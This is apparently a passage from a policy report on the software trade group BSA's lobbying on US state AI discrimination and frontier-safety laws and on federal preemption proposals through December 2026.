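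EPIC (2025) and other groups supported the bill as a common-sense way to reduce inaccurate and discriminatory decisions. Bauer-Kahan held it back on September 12, 2025, just before the legislature adjourned. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped stop it. BSA was one of several opponents, and its share in that result is impossible to measure. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026. In July, Miller (2026) reported in *Calif. advances broad workplace AI bills despite business opposition* that they were advancing bills that would require human oversight of employment decisions.

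BSA made its fullest argument about liability in its letter on Maryland's SB 827, a 2026 chatbot bill. The bill would have imposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. It would also have required monthly safety tests and users' consent before a company trains AI on what they type, and it would have let individuals sue. BSA asked the committee to remove strict liability, limit the bill to high-risk uses, and leave enforcement to the attorney general. It argued that strict liability punishes outcomes rather than conduct, which suits AI badly because so much depends on the deployer. A developer might build a system that is safe for one purpose, and a customer might use it for another. Product liability law already addresses part of this concern, since a claimant normally has to show that the product was defective, and misuse can be a defense. BSA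 had a stronger objection to the bill's breadth, saying it would require monthly testing even of low-risk systems.

### Workday's model bill and the critics

The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, published in early 2024, described a confidential model bill by Workday, a BSA member. Bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington contained language closely resembling it. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after receiving the model, and a Washington legislator said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, so language may also have spread from one legislature to another.

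The California bill, AB 2930, was Bauer-Kahan's earlier attempt to legislate on the same subject. Workday and Microsoft publicly supported it when Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and Workday said it had contributed to the bill. After amendments, Workday changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended", according to Pluribus News. The bill did not become law.

In at least six states, the bills covered only tools built or adapted to be the "controlling factor" in a decision, and critics focused on that phrase. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because an employer could say that a person had the final word. Workday defended the distinction, saying that a decision by an informed, accountable human who stays in control differs from one that AI controls. BSA's proposals for Colorado and California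 use different wording but rely on the same distinction, so they are open to the same objection.

In *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation. It says the bills have been introduced in at least 11 states and let the industry appear to invite regulation while doing little to protect workers. Pham and colleagues looked for long shared passages and found that close copies of Workday's model were much rarer in 2025 than in 2024. The union may be counting bills that borrow only a phrase or two.

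Two other disagreements remain, over who checks a system and who can sue. Scherer objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it carries out its own impact assessment. Workday called such assessments a "tried and tested tool". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that most people expect to be able to sue an employer that discriminates against them. BSA answers, in both the California and Maryland letters, that a single regulator gives companies consistent guidance, while courts may reach conflicting conclusions.

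That answer depends on a regulator with enough staff, and critics doubt that attorneys general have enough. Colorado's budget for the new act gives the critics some support. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees.

The Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) that by June 2026 states had stepped back from broad attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, largely because governors thought the measures were too hard on the industry. Colorado only partly fits this account, because its legislators dropped most of the 2024 Act but, over BSA's objections, kept developers accountable for discrimination.

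## BSA and federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, while BSA was asking states to align their AI laws, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of those laws for ten years. The moratorium covered state regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to McDermott's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* (2025). IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that a late change exempted laws with criminal penalties.

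State lawmakers saw the ban as an intrusion on their authority and their duty to their constituents, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. Common Sense Media and others argued in a letter that families relied on state protections and that Congress should not remove them in a rushed budget bill. In the Senate's softer version, the ban became a "temporary pause" that states had to accept to receive certain federal broadband money.

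On June 26, days before the Senate voted, BSA's Albright said the moratorium "seeks to address a worst-case scenario" in which conflicting state laws burden both the companies that develop AI and those that use it (BSA, 2025). Albright called for clear national standards, but neither asked senators to support the moratorium nor opposed it. BSA had reason to hesitate, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without creating the national ones BSA wanted.

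On June 30, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed a compromise meant to spare laws such as Tennessee's protection of artists' voices from the moratorium. It exempted only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and EPIC (2025) argued that states might still be unable to enforce laws like Tennessee's. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and President Trump signed the budget bill without it on July 4 (McDermott, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2025).

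By November, Republicans in Congress were seeking support for a similar measure (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and withheld some broadband money from states with laws it considered "onerous". The order did not itself override any state law (Alston & Bird, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation*, 2025). It criticized Colorado's AI Act by name, and Trump issued it despite objections from attorneys general of both parties (VanDruff and Gorecki, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025).

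BSA (2025) welcomed the order the same day, mainly because it directed the White House to draft a national law. BSA wanted that law "grounded in areas of consensus" and did not comment on the lawsuits or the withheld money. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) expressed stronger support for the order's measures against state laws, though the Chamber also asked Congress to act.

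MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers held back on AI legislation that session because the order threatened broadband money. But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming onerous state laws, and legislators in other states kept introducing bills.

### "Preemption With Precision"

In January 2026 Albright published BSA's own proposal, *Preemption With Precision*. Under it, when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, the federal law would override state laws on that issue. States could keep legislating on every other issue. The extent of preemption would therefore depend on how much Congress could agree on.

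Albright argued that this would spare companies a patchwork of state rules on the same issue and make it easier to win votes from both parties. It would also let Congress act gradually, legislating on one issue while federal agencies worked on technical standards for others, and borrow ideas that states had already tried. Albright said states would keep an important role, and mentioned consumer protection, fraud and workplace protections. The argument about votes was probably the most persuasive, since the Senate had just rejected a broad moratorium almost unanimously.

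Albright's example was the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires their developers to assess safety, publish safety documents and report incidents. New York had passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and was about to amend it to match California's more closely. Albright thought Congress should handle frontier model safety because it involves national security, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Agreement also looked possible. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will find and manage serious risks.

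Albright sketched a federal law that would require developers of frontier models that pose certain risks to write such a framework and disclose relevant information about it. The law could also set out voluntary disclosures and give companies that comply a safe harbor from the states' transparency requirements. If a developer met the federal standard, California could not penalize it for leaving out something that only SB 53 requires. A developer that fell short would presumably still have to obey SB 53. Full preemption would go further and end the state requirement for everyone. Albright proposed both and did not explain how they would fit together.

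The sketch also does not specify whether developers would report incidents to the federal government. If they would not, California's right to keep collecting its own reports would depend on whether incident reporting and safety frameworks count as "the same issue". The principle does not require the federal law to be as strict as the state laws it replaces.

Few of BSA's members train frontier models, and the state bills BSA had fought hardest over concerned hiring, lending and similar decisions. A federal law on frontier models would not affect those bills. Albright acknowledged that frontier safety was only one of many AI issues that policymakers should address.

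### From the White House framework to the July letter

On March 20, the White House published its recommendations for a national AI law, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". In BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), Espinel welcomed the recommendations and highlighted the parts on fraud, workforce training, developers' access to training data, and testing. She repeated BSA's call for "Preemption with Precision" and for "appropriate state-level flexibility", but did not say whether the White House plan provided it.

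On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, and all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deploying a model, and exempts laws of general applicability and rules on what happens after deployment.

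The draft went further than BSA's principle. Its main safety duties applied only to frontier developers, but it would have overridden state laws on the development of all models. A state rule on how companies train small models would have lapsed with no federal rule to replace it.

BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" that day and offered to comment on its definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting rules. It did not mention preemption, even though it had published a principle on the subject five months earlier. BSA may have raised the matter in private, or it may have seen no reason to complain about a bill that overrode more state law than it had asked for.

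BSA's next detailed statement was a letter of July 10 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee. In it, BSA wrote that an effective national framework "should address both AI development and use and preempt corresponding state obligations". The letter, signed by Shaundra Watson, a senior policy director, also indicates what such a framework might contain:

- **High-risk uses:** As in 2023, BSA asked for rules that target high-risk uses, such as decisions on people's eligibility for "important life opportunities", which would include jobs and loans.
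- **AI-generated media:** Developers of generative AI applications should embed machine-readable information about the origin of images, audio and video. BSA opposes visible labels because people can easily remove or fake them.
- **Deepfakes:** Public figures, artists and other creators should have a right to stop unauthorized imitations of themselves.
- **Frontier models:** Rules should apply only to models that exceed a high computing threshold and have dangerous capabilities. Any incident reporting should be narrow, covering events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and reports should go to one national body.

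One reading of the July letter is that BSA wanted Congress to override more state law than it did in January. In the January article, BSA treated a law on frontier safety alone as worthwhile and left workplace and consumer protection to the states. According to the July letter, an effective framework must cover AI use, and the letter does not mention any continuing role for the states. In its summary of the letter, posted on July 14, BSA (2026) called for a single standard that "preempts a patchwork of state laws", without the limiting word "corresponding".

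On the other reading, BSA was applying the same principle to a broader federal law. "Corresponding" obligations are much the same as laws on the same issue, so a federal law on hiring software would override only state laws on hiring software. BSA had also wanted federal rules on AI use since at least 2023, when Espinel asked Congress for a law on high-risk AI.

The second reading fits the wording better, but the change still matters. BSA kept its rule for deciding which state laws should be preempted and asked for a federal law that would bring many more of them under that rule. It may have done so partly because Colorado had adopted its ADMT law in May over BSA's objections and the June draft mostly left AI use to the states. The change could also partly reflect the different writers, since Albright wrote the January article and Watson signed the letter.

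### Which state laws would survive

The difference matters most for laws like Colorado's. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which revises the June draft's rules on frontier models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the kind of law the clause targets. States would keep their rules on how companies use AI, as well as laws protecting minors.

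This was close to BSA's January proposal. The table compares it with the other proposals, treating the July letter as if Congress had enacted the kind of framework BSA wanted.

| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | June 2026 draft | Framework in BSA's July letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier models | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably falls | Falls for three years | Falls where federal duties correspond to it |
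| Colorado's ADMT law, on consequential decisions | Unenforceable for ten years | Survives | Disputed; deployers' notices probably survive | Falls if Congress regulates the same decisions |
| A law against distributing deepfakes | Survives if the penalties are criminal; otherwise in doubt | Survives | Survives | Falls if Congress covers the same kind of deepfake |

The FRONTIER Act would probably override SB 53. The Act's clause bars only "new" obligations, and California had already enacted SB 53, but the summary suggests that the sponsors meant to override it anyway.

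Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the June draft would almost certainly override the Colorado law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that courts would look at what a state law does, not just at how it is worded. Bullock cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law did not let the state do. By the same logic, a state could not get around the draft by banning the sale of models trained in a way it disliked.

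That argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to the whole Colorado law. An employer can tell a rejected applicant that software ranked the applications, and no one has to change how the software was built. The duty to give notice therefore looks like a rule on use, and the draft exempted such rules. Developers' duties to describe their training data and known limitations are less clearly rules on use, though a company can meet those too by writing a document.

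Federal preemption would probably also override some state deepfake laws and leave others in force. The June draft would not override a ban on distributing deepfakes, but Bullock expected it to override a Texas ban on developing a system with the intent to produce illegal ones. Under BSA's framework, a federal right for artists to control imitations of their voices would replace similar state rights. A state law on deepfakes of election candidates might well survive, because BSA did not ask in its letter for federal rules on elections.

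### The arguments for and against

Bullock wanted a federal law, arguing that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to oversee complicated safety audits. He called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. He was mainly concerned that it would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more capable and its risks harder to deny. States have found it easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so preempting state laws could leave the country with rules written for the AI of 2026.

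The draft's preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, and supporters could cite that limit in its defense. But three years is a long time for this technology, and the draft's transparency and audit requirements would expire on the same schedule.

Bullock criticizes preemption but would accept what he called one-to-one preemption, in which a strong federal rule replaces state rules on the same subject. This brings him closer to BSA's January position. After the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed it, he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. BSA was not among the supporters quoted there.

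Bullock and BSA differ on how good a federal replacement for state laws must be. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. BSA's principle would allow that exchange, because a weak federal law on an issue would displace state laws as completely as a strong one.

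Several business and free-market groups wanted to go further than BSA had in January. In Americans for Prosperity's letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), they asked Congress to temporarily override certain AI-specific state laws before it had written a national framework. CCIA and NetChoice, another technology trade group, signed the letter, but BSA did not. The signers argued that a patchwork of state laws raises prices and hurts startups most, since large companies can better afford to comply, and that a few states could set the rules for the whole country.

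The last two complaints are in tension. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they have something close to a single national standard, although only Californians elected the people who wrote it. The argument about startups is stronger against broad rules on AI use than against frontier laws, which target developers of the most advanced models. Most state AI laws require little or nothing of developers or deployers, according to MultiState, and a general pause would remove many of those too.

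The signers said that existing general laws would still apply during the pause and that a time limit would keep Congress's options open. However, Congress might never write the framework. Business groups had sought a national privacy law since 2019 without getting one. The pause would give companies immediate relief and less reason to press for federal rules. BSA's approach avoids this problem because state laws would fall only when a federal law on the same issue replaced them.

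CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

Some supporters of preemption doubted that Republicans could achieve it alone. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a free-market group, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that it would take a bipartisan compromise. BSA had said much the same in January. The June draft gave some support to that view, since Trahan and two other Democrats backed a bill that would override state laws in exchange for new federal duties.

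### The position in December 2026

The compromise did not last. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum without preempting more protective state laws. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

Two more bills on frontier AI had appeared by then. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared all three on December 4 and found that none would preempt stronger state laws. Each bill would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third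 parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three bills conflict with BSA's principle, because a developer would have to meet the federal requirements and any stricter state ones on the same issue. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule also resembles the kind of provision BSA had opposed in Colorado and Maryland. Democrats, who were due to take control of the House in January 2027, had little reason to offer industry broader preemption than Trahan's revised bill did. No BSA response to any of the three bills is known, but two of them were only days old when Hashim and colleagues wrote.
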